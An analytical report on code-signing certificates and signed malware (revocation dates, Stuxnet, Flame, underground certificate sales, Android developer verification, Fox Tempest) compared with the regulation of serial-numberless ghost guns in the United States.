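Each revocation has an effective date, and signatures time-stamped before that date remain valid. Choosing the date can be difficult, as an invented case shows. An authority issues a certificate in March, and the publisher uses it to sign version 1 of its program in May. A thief copies the key in September and signs malware in October. The publisher suspects nothing and signs version 2 in November, then discovers the theft in December. The authority could choose any of three dates:

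| Program | Revoked from March (issue) | Revoked from September (theft) | Revoked from December (discovery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, signed in May | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Malware, signed in October | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Version 2, signed in November | Fails | Fails | Passes |

September is the best choice, although the publisher would have to re-sign version 2 with a new certificate. But the authority may not know when the theft happened, and then it has to risk either breaking legitimate programs or leaving malware with a valid signature. In 2017, authorities had different policies on this.

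### How signing became hard to avoid

Code signing on Windows began as a voluntary scheme. Microsoft (1996) launched Authenticode with VeriSign in August 1996, when web pages had begun to send programs to visitors' computers. The signing tools were free, but VeriSign charged $20 for an individual's certificate and $400 for a company's. Microsoft's browser warned users if someone had altered a program after its publisher signed it. Twenty developers had signed programs by the launch, and Microsoft (1996) said in another announcement that September that more than 50 companies supported the scheme.

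Microsoft later gave publishers stronger reasons to sign. When a program requests administrator access, Windows shows the publisher's name or a notice that it cannot identify the publisher. Microsoft's SmartScreen filter also assesses the reputation of the publishers of downloaded programs. In 2017, a publisher with an ordinary certificate had to build that reputation gradually, while one that had passed stricter identity checks, known as extended validation, received it immediately. Some antivirus products also used code signatures to avoid false alarms, so the antivirus company Symantec strongly recommended signing.

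An honest company that sells software can therefore lose far more by leaving a program unsigned than it pays for a certificate, because customers may abandon an installation when they see a warning about an unknown developer. A volunteer who gives a program away has less incentive to sign it, with no sales to lose. The share of honest Windows programs that carry a signature is hard to estimate, partly because there is no public list of certificates.

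Ordinary Windows programs can still run without a signature if the user clicks past the warning. Microsoft is stricter about drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware such as a graphics card, because a malicious driver can take over the whole computer. Kim and colleagues date the signing requirement for drivers to Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007. Starting with a 2016 version of Windows 10, makers of new drivers that run in the system's core also needed an extended-validation certificate.

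Apple went further than Microsoft with ordinary programs. Since the App Store opened in 2008, iPhones have by default blocked apps without a signature that Apple accepts. Macs are more permissive, but in 2019 Apple began to require notarisation for new software from outside its store. The developer signs the program with a certificate from Apple and uploads it, and Apple's automated system scans it for malware before approving it. A Mac blocks a program that lacks this approval unless the owner overrides it. The scan, which ordinary signing does not include, can miss new malware.

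Microsoft and Apple imposed these rules through their own products, mostly without statutory backing. American gun dealers record serial numbers because the law requires it and an inspector may visit, whereas Apple programmed every Mac to check for notarisation, at almost no cost per check.

### Common rules for certificate authorities

These checks depend on certificate authorities doing their job properly. The authorities and the software companies that rely on them agree on common rules through the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. The revision history in the Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) begins in August 2019.

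The rules require authorities to identify the publisher accurately. They allow evidence such as a letter from an accountant, lawyer or government official, or a signed declaration that includes the number of an identity document. Since March 2025, an authority that relies on a company registry for these checks must first publicly disclose which registry it uses.

Since June 2023, certificate authorities have had to ensure that publishers generate, store and use their private keys in secure hardware. The hardware makes the keys much harder to copy, but it gives less protection if an intruder controls the computer that sends programs to it for signing.

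The latest major change, in force since 1 March 2026, cut the maximum life of a certificate from 39 months to 460 days, or about 15 months. Someone who steals a key now has less time to sign new malware before the certificate expires. The change does not affect malware that already has a time-stamped signature, and blocking it still requires revoking the certificate.

Microsoft proposed the shorter limit, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025). Seven certificate authorities voted for it and two abstained. Microsoft cast the only vote among the companies whose software relies on certificates. The Forum's bylaws require at least one vote in favour from each group, so the authorities could not have passed the change alone.

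Microsoft's power over certificate authorities also extends beyond the Forum. A software company can require authorities to follow the common rules if they want their root certificates included in its products. If it removes a root, its products stop trusting the signatures that depend on that root, and the authority's certificates lose most of their value to publishers. Microsoft could therefore probably have imposed the shorter limit without a vote.

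### Android developer verification

Android apps have long carried signatures, but developers could sign them with certificates they made themselves. A signature therefore showed that an update came from the original app's developer without identifying that developer. Google is now adding a register that links those signatures to people and companies.

*A new layer of security for certified Android devices* (Frey, 2025) announced that developers would have to verify their identity with Google and register their apps, including those they distribute outside its store. According to the campaign group Keep Android Open, registration involves paying a fee, accepting Google's terms, and providing government identification, evidence of the developer's signing key and a list of the developer's apps.

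Google's main argument for verifying developers' identities is that anonymous developers can release another harmful app soon after Google removes the first. Frey compares verification to an airport identity check, which is separate from bag screening. Frey reports that Google found over 50 times more malware from internet downloads than from its Play store. This is evidence that such downloads are riskier, but it doesn't show that identity checks would make them safer, because Google also screens the apps in its store. Google has required verification on Play since 2023 and calls it helpful, but Frey gives no before-and-after figures.

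Enforcement began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It applies to Google-certified phones running Android 7 or later, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. Google had originally said that the rule would cover any app installed on these phones, but its *Frequently asked questions* limits the first phase to Google Play and the stores of six phone makers. The rule therefore doesn't yet cover direct downloads from websites, even though Google's malware figure concerned downloads from the internet. The worldwide roll-out will start in January 2027 with the same seven stores and extend to every source of apps over several months.

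Independent developers and digital-rights groups have objected strongly. Keep Android Open's open letter, *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026), lists 54 organisations as signatories, including F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source apps. They argue that Google should not control apps that people distribute outside its store, and that registration would let it disable any app on all certified phones. They also argue that fees and identity checks could deter volunteers, and that sanctions could prevent developers in some countries from registering. Finally, they warn that governments could demand the database of developers, which would endanger people who work on internet freedom in countries that criminalise it.

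EFF asked why Google needs a driver's licence to evaluate whether an app is safe. Google's stated purpose is to identify repeat offenders, not to evaluate apps, so its airport comparison is an answer to EFF's question but not to the concern about the database.

Google has made several concessions. In *Let's talk security*, it promised in September 2025 that sideloading (installing apps from outside an official store) "is not going away". It exempted apps that developers install from a computer with Android's own tools, and apps that companies install on phones they manage. Students and hobbyists can get free accounts without showing government identification. Google at first limited these accounts to sharing apps with 20 devices, then raised the limit to 50.

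The largest concession lets users install unregistered apps after a one-time procedure. They change a setting, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone and wait a day before confirming the choice. Google says that the restart cuts off a scammer who is on the phone or has remote access, and that the wait gives the victim time to think. Users can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely, though a warning still appears with each one.

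This largely answers the objection that owners would lose control of their phones, but it helps developers less. A volunteer who wants to offer an app to the public without registering must persuade every new user to go through the procedure, and the free account is limited to 50 devices.

Registered apps account for over 99 per cent of Android installs worldwide, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). That suggests very high compliance among the developers of popular apps, many of whom had already verified their identity for Google Play. It is much weaker evidence of compliance among small independent developers, because thousands of little-used apps could make up the remaining installs. The figure also doesn't show how many of the unregistered apps are malware and how many are hobby projects.

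## Signed malware, 2003 to 2026

A valid signature on malware is usually a wrongly held mark, made with a stolen key or with a certificate that someone got under a false identity. The earliest case in the 2017 study by Kim and colleagues dates from 2003, but the problem became widely known through Stuxnet and Flame, which governments probably built.

### Stuxnet and Flame

Stuxnet's makers designed it to reprogram industrial control systems and hide the changes from their operators (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, 2011). Some of its drivers carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. A timeline from UT Austin dates the first signature to 25 January 2010. An antivirus company in Belarus reported the malware in June, and VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July. The next day, researchers found a driver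 with JMicron's signature.

Revoking Realtek's certificate did little to stop the malware. The certificate had already expired, according to Softpedia's *New Stuxnet Related Malware Signed Using Certificate from JMicron*, so it was no longer much use for signing new malware. VeriSign set the revocation to take effect from the day the malware was signed, which also invalidated legitimate Realtek programs signed after that date. But Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky, said Windows would still load the malicious driver without warning. Presumably Windows did not check for revocation when loading drivers.

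Flame, which came to light in 2012, could pass itself off as a Windows update because its makers had forged a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft, rather than using a stolen key. They exploited a weakness in MD5, an old method of computing fingerprints, that allowed two different certificates to have the same fingerprint. The forgery also depended on a mistake by Microsoft, which ran a software licensing authority whose certificates could be misused to sign code, according to *Alert (TA12-156A)*, a US government warning. By default, these certificates would not have worked on Windows Vista or later, as Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) notes, so the attackers needed the forgery.

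Stuxnet abused users' trust that hardware companies would guard their keys, while Flame abused trust in the MD5 hash function and in Microsoft. Flame's method was easier to block because Microsoft controlled everything involved. According to eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*, Microsoft withdrew trust from the affected certificates, stopped its licensing system from producing certificates that could sign code, and gave that system a separate certificate chain. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Microsoft also planned to strengthen Windows Update. In 2013 Microsoft stopped accepting MD5 certificates, which Zhao and colleagues say made such forgeries largely impractical.

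To prevent another attack like Stuxnet, every software publisher had to change how it stored its signing keys. At the end of 2016, industry guidelines called for publishers to keep these keys in secure hardware, but Kim and colleagues found that only one of the ten largest certificate authorities had a policy that followed them. The current hardware rule took effect in June 2023, thirteen years after Stuxnet.

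### Adware and stolen keys

*Certified PUP*, by Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, was the first systematic study of signed malware. It examined about 356,000 suspicious Windows files in malware collections from 2006 to early 2015, of which some 142,000 were signed. Between 88 and 95 per cent of the signed files were potentially unwanted programs, such as software that fills a computer with advertisements. The remaining 5 to 12 per cent were malware, such as programs that steal passwords.

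The companies behind adware are real and often have no need to hide, so an authority can check their identity properly and still issue a certificate. Recognised authorities had issued certificates for 99.8 per cent of the signed adware and similar programs, compared with 37 per cent of the signed malware. This suggests that identity checks kept some malware authors out, though others may not have applied for one of these certificates.

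Certificate authorities had revoked only 17 per cent of the certificates used for malware. Kotzias and colleagues also read the policies of 17 authorities and brands that sold code-signing certificates. Six had a specific clause about revoking a certificate used for malicious code, and only four gave an address or form for reporting abuse.

Kim and colleagues concentrated on malware, using reports from Symantec antivirus products on 10.9 million computers. About one in 67 of the files these products detected was signed. The researchers removed adware and kept only files that at least 20 antivirus engines had flagged as malicious. That left 325 signed malware files, of which 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 certificates. The strict threshold made mistakes less likely but reduced the sample, which would have been 1,136 files with a threshold of five engines.

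They judged that thieves had stolen the keys to 72 of the 111 certificates. Impostors had obtained 22 in the names of real companies or people, and shell companies had obtained five. Three more belonged to developers whose infected computers had added malicious code to the developers' programs. They could not explain the other nine. They inferred that a key was stolen mainly when the same certificate had signed both legitimate programs and malware. This is a sensible test, but a criminal could pass for a theft victim by signing some harmless programs too.

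Certificate authorities had revoked 27 of the certificates, or 24 per cent. They revoked four of the five shell-company certificates and 41 per cent of the impostors', but only 15 per cent of the stolen ones. One possible reason is that revoking a stolen certificate can break an honest publisher's software, while a shell company has no honest customers who would complain. Also, five of the eight publishers that replied to the researchers hadn't known that anyone was misusing their certificates.

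### How long revocation takes

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, measured revocation delays by checking 215 revocation lists every day from April to September 2017. For certificates used to sign malware, the average delay between antivirus companies first detecting the malware and the revocation appearing was 171 days, and the median was 38. Industry rules gave certificate authorities seven days to revoke a certificate after someone reported the abuse, though an authority may not have received a report straight away.

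The average is much higher than the median because a few cases took years, and the longest took more than four. These figures leave out certificates that nobody had revoked by the end of the study, so they understate how long an abused certificate typically stays in use.

An authority can't revoke a certificate if nobody has noticed the abuse. To estimate how many cases went unseen, the researchers borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. It compares two incomplete samples:

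estimated total = (number in sample A × number in sample B) / number in both

Suppose one source lists 100 abused certificates, another lists 80, and 20 are in both. The first source includes a quarter of the second source's certificates. If it also includes a quarter of all abused certificates, the total is about 400. The two sources together list 160 of them, or 40 per cent.

With real data from Symantec and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, the combined figure was about 36.5 per cent. The researchers estimated that between 1,004 and 1,786 unrevoked certificates were in use for malware in a typical week. They treat this as a minimum because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

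Authorities also set the effective date too late for some revocations. The study lists 62 such certificates in its summary but 45 in its main text. Using the lower count, this error affected about 5 per cent of the revocations that took effect after the certificate's issue date and left 250 malware files with valid signatures.

### The underground trade

By 2017 malware authors could buy code-signing certificates from online vendors. Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, searched 28 forums and dozens of other sites and found four leading vendors. All four said they sold certificates newly issued by an authority, each to only one customer. Most standard certificates cost $350 to $500. Extended-validation certificates, which require stricter identity checks, cost $1,600 to $3,000. Recorded Future's *The Use of Counterfeit Code Signing Certificates Is on the Rise* reported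 similar prices, starting at $299.

The most active vendor also opened an online shop that displayed its stock. The researchers checked it every five minutes for 104 days and counted 41 sales worth $16,150. The shop charged $350 for one authority's certificates and $500 for another's. Kotzias and colleagues give the 2015 list prices for legitimate buyers as $172 and $299. A criminal therefore paid roughly $200 extra to get past the identity check, a small sum for anyone who expects to make money from malware.

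Buyers also wanted to avoid warnings from SmartScreen, Microsoft's reputation filter. One vendor charged $400 for an ordinary certificate and $800 for one that already had a good reputation. Vendors were less worried about revocation, which they often said "takes ages". But some offered a free or cheap replacement if defenders blacklisted a certificate too soon, so buyers evidently saw blacklisting as a risk.

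Over seven months in 2017 the researchers also collected 188,421 malware files, of which 14,221 (7.5 per cent) were correctly signed, using 1,163 certificates. About 45 per cent of the certificates whose use they could date had signed malware within a month of issue. Thieves who steal keys from honest companies would seldom get certificates that new. Kozák and colleagues concluded that most malware authors no longer relied on stolen certificates and that the underground market had become their main source.

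The evidence that malware authors moved away from stolen certificates is fairly strong, but the evidence that they bought certificates from vendors instead is weaker. The shop's 41 sales equal less than 4 per cent of the certificates found in malware, and the researchers could link only five of the certificates found in malware to the shop, by indirect evidence. Vendors also made private sales that nobody could count, and some malware authors may have deceived the certificate authorities directly instead of paying a vendor.

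### The NDSS study of 3.2 million files

Zhao and colleagues presented the largest study so far at NDSS, a computer-security conference, in February 2026. They combined files from VirusShare, a public malware collection, with a much larger set from a security company. They kept 3,216,113 signed files that at least three antivirus engines had flagged as malicious. These files carried 43,286 different certificates. Some 59 per cent of the files were adware or other unwanted programs, and the remaining 1,330,838 were malware.

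The researchers sorted the abuse into five types, depending on whether the signature was valid and how the attacker had obtained the certificate. The table gives their counts for malware, with a separate row for certificates they could not classify:

| Type of abuse | Malware files | Certificates | What Windows tells the user |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Invalid signature | 1,092,762 | 15,539 | Unknown developer |
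| Certificate from an untrusted source | 9,872 | 7,989 | Unknown developer |
| Stolen key | 7,010 | 238 | Verified developer |
| Stolen identity | 2,933 | 184 | Verified developer |
| Invented identity | 1,071 | 114 | Verified developer |
| From a public authority, route unknown | 217,469 | 11,261 | Verified developer |
| **Total** | **1,330,838** | **32,155** | |

(The rows add up to more than the totals because some files carry two signatures and some certificates appear under more than one type.)

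An invalid signature is one that Windows cannot recognise or that does not match the file. Zhao and colleagues say that invalid signatures "accounted for 89.5%" without saying of what. In their table, invalid signatures make up 82 per cent of malware files, 40 per cent of all the files, and 98 per cent of the malware they could classify. The 89.5 per cent may refer to the years before 2017, when they say invalid signatures were dominant.

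The difference matters because an invalid signature doesn't get past Windows' own check. Only 17 per cent of the malware files in the study carried a signature backed by a public certificate authority. An invalid signature is closer to a forged mark than a stolen one, though it may still help an attacker, since Kim and colleagues found in 2017 that some antivirus products checked signatures badly.

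The study provides much less evidence about how attackers obtained working certificates. Public authorities had issued 23,252 of the certificates in the whole collection, and 22,650 of these (97 per cent) remain unclassified. The researchers relied mainly on the reasons that authorities publish when they revoke a certificate, and only 598 revocations had a specific reason. The counts for stolen keys, stolen identities and invented identities therefore reflect cases that authorities noticed and explained, and we can't tell from them which route is most common.

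Zhao and colleagues also report that the number of malware files using the more advanced methods increased fourfold between 2010–2016 and 2017–2023. These are raw counts, so the increase could reflect the security company collecting more files in the later period. The evidence that the problem is widespread is stronger, since the certificates used for malware came from 46 authorities and named holders in 114 countries.

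Revocation seems to have improved little in ten years. Certificate authorities had revoked 2,072 (17.56 per cent) of the 11,797 publicly issued certificates used to sign malware. Kotzias and colleagues had found 17 per cent in 2015, and Kim and colleagues 24 per cent in 2017. The samples differ too much to establish a trend, but authorities had left most of the abused certificates unrevoked in all three. Revocation has worked better for newer certificates, as most of the effective revocations involved certificates issued recently, especially after 2019.

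Of the 228,206 malware files with publicly issued certificates, 91,346 (40 per cent) still passed Microsoft's signature check, which includes a check for revocation. Some of these files had certificates that authorities had revoked from too late a date. This error affected 322 (24 per cent) of the 1,354 revoked certificates with time-stamped malware. The 2018 study found a rate of 5 per cent, but it included certificates revoked for reasons unrelated to malware.

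Many of the rest can no longer be revoked. By default, Windows expects an authority's revocation list to be signed by the same intermediate certificate that issued the publisher's certificate. Once the intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy the key that signs the list, and some authorities have closed. Zhao and colleagues call the publishers' certificates left in this state "ghost certificates". They found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates (39 per cent) met the conditions for this, and one large authority confirmed that it could not revoke a certificate they had reported. The number will grow unless Microsoft or the authorities change how revocation works, because every intermediate certificate eventually expires.

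The certificate authorities had also failed to stop repeat offenders. The rules forbid them to issue a new certificate to anyone they know has deliberately signed malware. Yet in one case Sectigo, a large authority, revoked two certificates and then issued 16 more to what appears to be the same attacker, who used false identities. It later revoked only about half of the new ones.

### Fox Tempest

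Zhao and colleagues found that Microsoft's own certificates had a low rate of abuse, and suggested that the company might be very good at preventing abuse. Their data ended in 2024. From May 2025, a criminal group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest used the company's signing service to put valid signatures on other criminals' malware.

The service, Artifact Signing, gives verified publishers certificates that last only 72 hours. Fox Tempest obtained more than a thousand of them through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen identities of people or organisations in the United States and Canada. Fox Tempest's customers uploaded malware and got it back signed, often disguised as a familiar program such as Microsoft Teams. These customers included several groups that spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

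The shop that Kozák and colleagues watched sold certificates for buyers to use themselves, whereas Fox Tempest kept control of its certificates and sold signatures. Selling signatures suits short-lived certificates, because a buyer would otherwise need a new certificate every three days. Time-stamped signatures stay valid after their certificates expire, so Microsoft still had to revoke the certificates, and says it revoked over a thousand.

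In May 2026 Microsoft announced a lawsuit against the group in a New York federal court, seized its website and took hundreds of its virtual machines (rented computers in a data centre) offline, according to the company's *Disrupting Fox Tempest*. In February, as Microsoft closed accounts and revoked certificates, the group had moved its customers to virtual machines set up for signing. After further pressure, it tried to move them to another company's signing service. Microsoft reports that customers complained about losing access, which suggests that the action hurt the business, but it gives no figures for how much signed malware appeared before and after.

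Microsoft's text lists Fox Tempest's plans at $5,000, $7,500 and $9,000, but its description of the group's order form gives $7,500, $8,500 and $9,500. Customers who paid more moved up the queue. Microsoft says the business made millions of dollars. Even $2 million would have taken more than 200 sales at $9,500, the highest of these prices.

These prices are good evidence that a valid signature still helps malware succeed, because ransomware groups would not pay thousands of dollars for something they could easily do without. By comparison, another criminal service that Microsoft shut down in 2026 rented out computers for as little as $24 a month. But the prices mostly reflect what a signature is worth to buyers, and Fox Tempest may have spent much less to deceive Microsoft.

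Fox Tempest's $5,000 price is also not directly comparable with the few hundred dollars that a standard certificate cost in 2017, so the two prices don't show that the barrier has risen twentyfold. Fox Tempest advertised its product as extended validation, for which vendors already charged up to $3,000 in 2017, and it sold a continuing service instead of a single certificate. A price of $5,000 probably excludes many small-time criminals, but it is a minor expense for a ransomware group that takes in millions.

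### Failure or higher costs

The view that code signing has failed dates back to Stuxnet. *Scary Security Developments* (2010), a post on a Columbia University computer-science site, noted that Stuxnet's signature had strongly identified a reputable company as the source of the code, and concluded, "Perhaps such schemes aren't that helpful as a security measure."

The name in a malware certificate usually doesn't identify the malware's author, because it belongs to a victim or to a company that exists only on paper. But a false name can still help investigators link attacks, as taggants helped Swiss police link bombings. Zhao and colleagues grouped certificates that shared a key or had very similar names, and found 3,484 groups in which one holder seemed to have several certificates. Microsoft likewise attributed over a thousand certificates to Fox Tempest.

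The case for signing is stronger if the aim is to check programs before they run. More than 92 per cent of the malware that Kozák and colleagues collected had no correct signature, and most of the signed malware in the NDSS study had an invalid one. Valid signatures are probably too expensive or too hard to get for some malware authors, but many others probably don't need one, because Windows lets people run an unsigned program if they click past the warning. The money that criminals pay for signatures is therefore better evidence of a barrier than the amount of unsigned malware.

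That barrier does little against a government. Stuxnet's makers had keys from two companies, and Flame's makers used a previously unknown form of cryptographic attack. The underground prices don't show what either operation cost, but a few thousand dollars will not deter a state capable of either.

Signing also gives defenders a certificate to revoke. In the NDSS study, each publicly issued certificate used for malware had signed an average of 19 malware files, and one from 2013 had signed 2,089. A single revocation with the right date can invalidate all of a certificate's malicious signatures, including those on files that no antivirus company has found yet. Defenders can't do this with unsigned malware, which they have to recognise by other means. However, certificate authorities had revoked fewer than one in five of the certificates.

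## Guns made without serial numbers, 2016 to 2026

Investigators cannot look up a gun that never had a serial number, and they have no equivalent of the revocation that a certificate authority can use against a stolen certificate. From 2017 to 2021 ATF identified a buyer for only about 1 per cent of the home-made guns that police submitted for tracing, according to USAFacts' *Ghost guns sent to the ATF have more than tripled since 2019*. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* puts the figure for all guns in those years at 77 per cent.

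Guns made without serial numbers are commonly called ghost guns, though ATF calls them privately made firearms. Most of them began as kits that companies sold openly.

### How a part could stop short of being a firearm

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires serial numbers only on what it calls firearms, which include a frame or receiver on its own. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress never defined "frame" or "receiver". In practice, ATF treated a part as a frame or receiver only once its manufacture had reached a certain stage. Before then, the part was not legally a firearm, so anyone could sell it without a licence, a serial number, a background check or a record of the buyer.

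Americans could always make guns for their own use, but few did, because it took skill and unusual tools. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, a chapter of its 2022 assessment of the gun trade, says sales of unfinished rifle receivers began to spread on the West Coast in 2009. ATF links the timing to a California law restricting assault weapons, so the first customers may have wanted a type of rifle that shops couldn't sell them, rather than specifically a gun without a serial number.

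Kits for pistols followed. One seller advertised a frame designed "to straddle the line between an ATF firearm classification and a DIY project", according to the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *California's Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* (2024). Court documents show that one company sold more than 200,000 kits into California in about six years. ATF later said that some kit products had counted as firearms even under the old definition. If that is right, the definition and weak enforcement were both partly to blame.

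Many buyers probably cared more about avoiding the background check than about the missing serial number. Of the people who had home-made guns in 2022 and 2023 and whose age police recorded, 6 per cent were under 18 and could not have bought any gun from a dealer. About 10 per cent of the guns came from cases of possession by a felon. But sellers used the same definition to avoid both running checks and marking guns, so a customer who wanted only to skip the check also got an untraceable gun.

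Critics within the police say that most ghost guns belong to law-abiding people, according to the gun-rights outlet AmmoLand. That is plausible, because California police recovered 37,064 ghost guns from 2018 to 2023, far fewer than the number of kits that one company sold there. But kits seem to have turned up in crime much more often than ordinary guns. According to The Smoking Gun's *New ATF Data Shows Surge in Ghost Guns, Switches, and Silencers*, American police requested about 3 million traces between 2017 and 2023, when dealers sold at least 91.6 million guns. Those traces equal about 3 per cent of the guns sold, while the California recoveries equal up to 19 per cent of the one company's kits. The California figure would still be about 9 per cent if the company's competitors together had sold as many kits as it did.

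### The federal counts

ATF has published two sets of yearly figures for suspected home-made guns that police recovered and submitted for tracing. The first comes from ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* (2022) and the second from a January 2025 update, also titled *Privately Made Firearms*:

| Year | Published 2022 | Published 2025 | Conversion devices, published 2025 |
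|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 1,758 | – | – |
| 2017 | 2,552 | 1,629 | – |
| 2018 | 3,960 | 2,648 | – |
| 2019 | 7,517 | 5,926 | 658 |
| 2020 | 10,109 | 8,504 | 148 |
| 2021 | 19,344 | 19,273 | 1,542 |
| 2022 | – | 27,232 | 2,924 |
| 2023 | – | 27,490 | 5,816 |
| **Total** | **45,240** | **92,702** | **11,088** |

The first series rises elevenfold between 2016 and 2021. In the second series, 54,722 of the 92,702 recoveries came in 2022 and 2023. The two series give different figures for the same years, especially the early ones, so any trend should use figures from only one column. The conversion devices are small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically. ATF includes them in its totals because each one is legally a machine gun.

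Some of the rise comes from better reporting, as ATF says. Police used to record many home-made guns under the name of the commercial maker whose design the guns copied. In November 2020 ATF changed its online tracing system to make home-made guns easier to flag, and it has been training officers to recognise them. ATF thinks its figures still miss many guns. So the counts are probably too low for every year, but the early ones are further off, which makes the growth look steeper than it was.

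Better reporting is unlikely to explain most of the growth. Even if police had recognised only a quarter of home-made guns in 2016 and all of them in 2021, the true number would have nearly tripled. In California, ghost gun recoveries rose from 1,572 in 2019 to nearly 11,000 in 2021, while recoveries of guns with serial numbers rose by 9 per cent. If officers had only relabelled guns, total recoveries would not have changed, but they grew by 30 per cent, and ghost guns made up more than two thirds of the increase.

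ATF connects about 6 per cent of these 92,702 guns to violent crimes: 1,692 to homicides or attempted homicides and 4,106 to other violent offences. For many of the rest, police recorded a weapons charge or gave no specific offence.

### Numbers for kits

ATF's new rule took effect on 24 August 2022. It treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun, and it covers unfinished frames and receivers in the same way. Companies that sell these products must get a licence, mark them with serial numbers, run background checks and keep records. The rule does not cover raw material. When ATF classifies a product, it can also consider any tools, instructions and marketing the seller supplies.

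People who make guns for themselves still don't have to put serial numbers on them, but a dealer who takes a home-made gun into stock must add one within seven days. The gun therefore enters the register when it is first sold commercially, if it ever is.

California had already tried to make home gunmakers mark their guns. Since 2018 it has required them to pass a background check and get a serial number from the state, and people who already owned unnumbered guns generally had until January 2019 to apply for one. By the end of 2023 the state had received applications for only 7,784 guns, presumably from the people least likely to commit a crime with them. Police recovered about five times as many ghost guns over the same period.

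The state's later laws, many of which took effect in mid-2022, targeted the kit industry. At least 17 states and the District of Columbia had a law on home-made guns by the time of ATF's 2025 update.

### Falling in the cities, flat in the country

Ghost gun recoveries in California fell by 23 per cent between 2021 and 2023, while recoveries of numbered guns fell by 1.7 per cent. A general drop in crime or police activity should have reduced both by similar proportions. By 2024 the fall for ghost guns had reached 31 per cent, according to *Glock Named Top Manufacturer of Crime Guns in California*, published by the gun-control site The Smoking Gun. The site's *California's Crime Gun Report Points to Glock and Turner's Outdoorsman* reports that ghost gun recoveries fell in 2025 for the fourth year in a row.

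Criminals don't seem to have replaced ghost guns with guns that have serial numbers, at least not one for one. California police recovered about 3,300 fewer crime guns of all kinds in 2024 than in 2021, roughly matching the drop in ghost guns.

The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, collected figures from other cities, some from police departments and some from a court brief:

| City | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
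|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Philadelphia | 575 | 526 | −9% |
| Baltimore | 516 | 347 | −33% |
| Washington | 500 | 407 | −19% |
| New York | 436 | 400 | −8% |
| Oakland | 354 | 305 | −14% |
| San Francisco | 224 | 195 | −13% |
| Boston | 104 | 86 | −17% |
| Newark | 64 | 39 | −39% |
| Hartford | 58 | 37 | −36% |
| Pittsburgh | 54 | 21 | −61% |
| **Total** | **2,885** | **2,363** | **−18%** |

(The Trace gives Baltimore's fall as 25 per cent, which doesn't match its own counts.)

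ATF's national total rose by 1 per cent in the same year. One reason for the difference is that the number of conversion devices doubled. Without them, the national count fell by about 11 per cent. That figure is rough because another table in ATF's update gives fewer devices for the two years combined. Splitting that smaller count between the years in the same proportion gives a fall of about 7 per cent.

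Conversion devices can greatly distort the totals. North Dakota had 17 recoveries from 2017 to 2021 and 998 in the next two years, of which at least 963 were conversion devices. A few large seizures could account for nearly all of them.

The cities are also a biased sample. Most of the figures come from the brief, in which 20 cities asked the Supreme Court to uphold the rule, and a city whose numbers were rising had less reason to join. The ten cities in the table account for only about a tenth of the national count. Elsewhere, police who had just learned to recognise ghost guns could have reported more of them even if the true number was falling. The two sources can agree quite well where they cover the same place, as in Washington, where police counted 907 ghost guns over the two years and ATF counted 946.

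It is harder to say how much of the fall was due to the federal rule. In California, the two highest quarters were in the middle of 2021, a year before the rule, and the state's own laws took effect at almost the same time as ATF's rule. The steepest drop came between the third and fourth quarters of 2022, just after the state laws and the federal rule took effect. City ordinances and lawsuits against the kit companies were also under way.

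Pennsylvania is a better comparison, because it is not on ATF's list of states with ghost gun laws. Recoveries in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh together fell by 13 per cent in 2023. This suggests the federal rule had some effect even without a state law, although two cities are not much evidence.

What happened to Polymer80, the largest kit maker, is better evidence. It had made more than 88 per cent of the ghost guns from 2017 to 2021 whose origin investigators could identify, and it shut down in 2024 after lawsuits and a collapse in sales. David Pucino of Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, argues that hobbyists would have kept buying kits with serial numbers, so the customers who left must have wanted to avoid the law. Some of them may have left only because of the extra paperwork or a higher price. But the episode shows that most of this unmarked supply depended on one company that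 could be regulated or sued.

Compliance was incomplete. In early 2025 The Trace checked 12 online shops known for selling kits and found at least four still offering them. A former ATF expert thought these shops were probably breaking the rule. Kits bought before August 2022 also remain in circulation, so even perfect compliance would reduce recoveries only slowly.

### The rule in court

The companies and gun owners who first challenged the rule argued that it went beyond the 1968 act. On 26 March 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that argument by 7 votes to 2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that a word such as "weapon" can cover an unfinished object when its purpose is obvious. He noted that the act already covers starter guns and that some kits are about as easy to turn into working guns. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that Congress had put "may readily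 be converted" in the definition of a weapon but not in the provision on frames and receivers. The court decided only that the rule was valid for at least some products, and left room for challenges over particular ones.

President Trump had ordered a review of his predecessor's gun rules a month earlier. In April 2026 the Justice Department asked for a pause in the litigation while ATF wrote a replacement. Within days, according to AmmoLand, the department told the challengers' lawyers there would be no new rule. The government gave no official explanation, but Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) confirms that it kept defending the rule in court.

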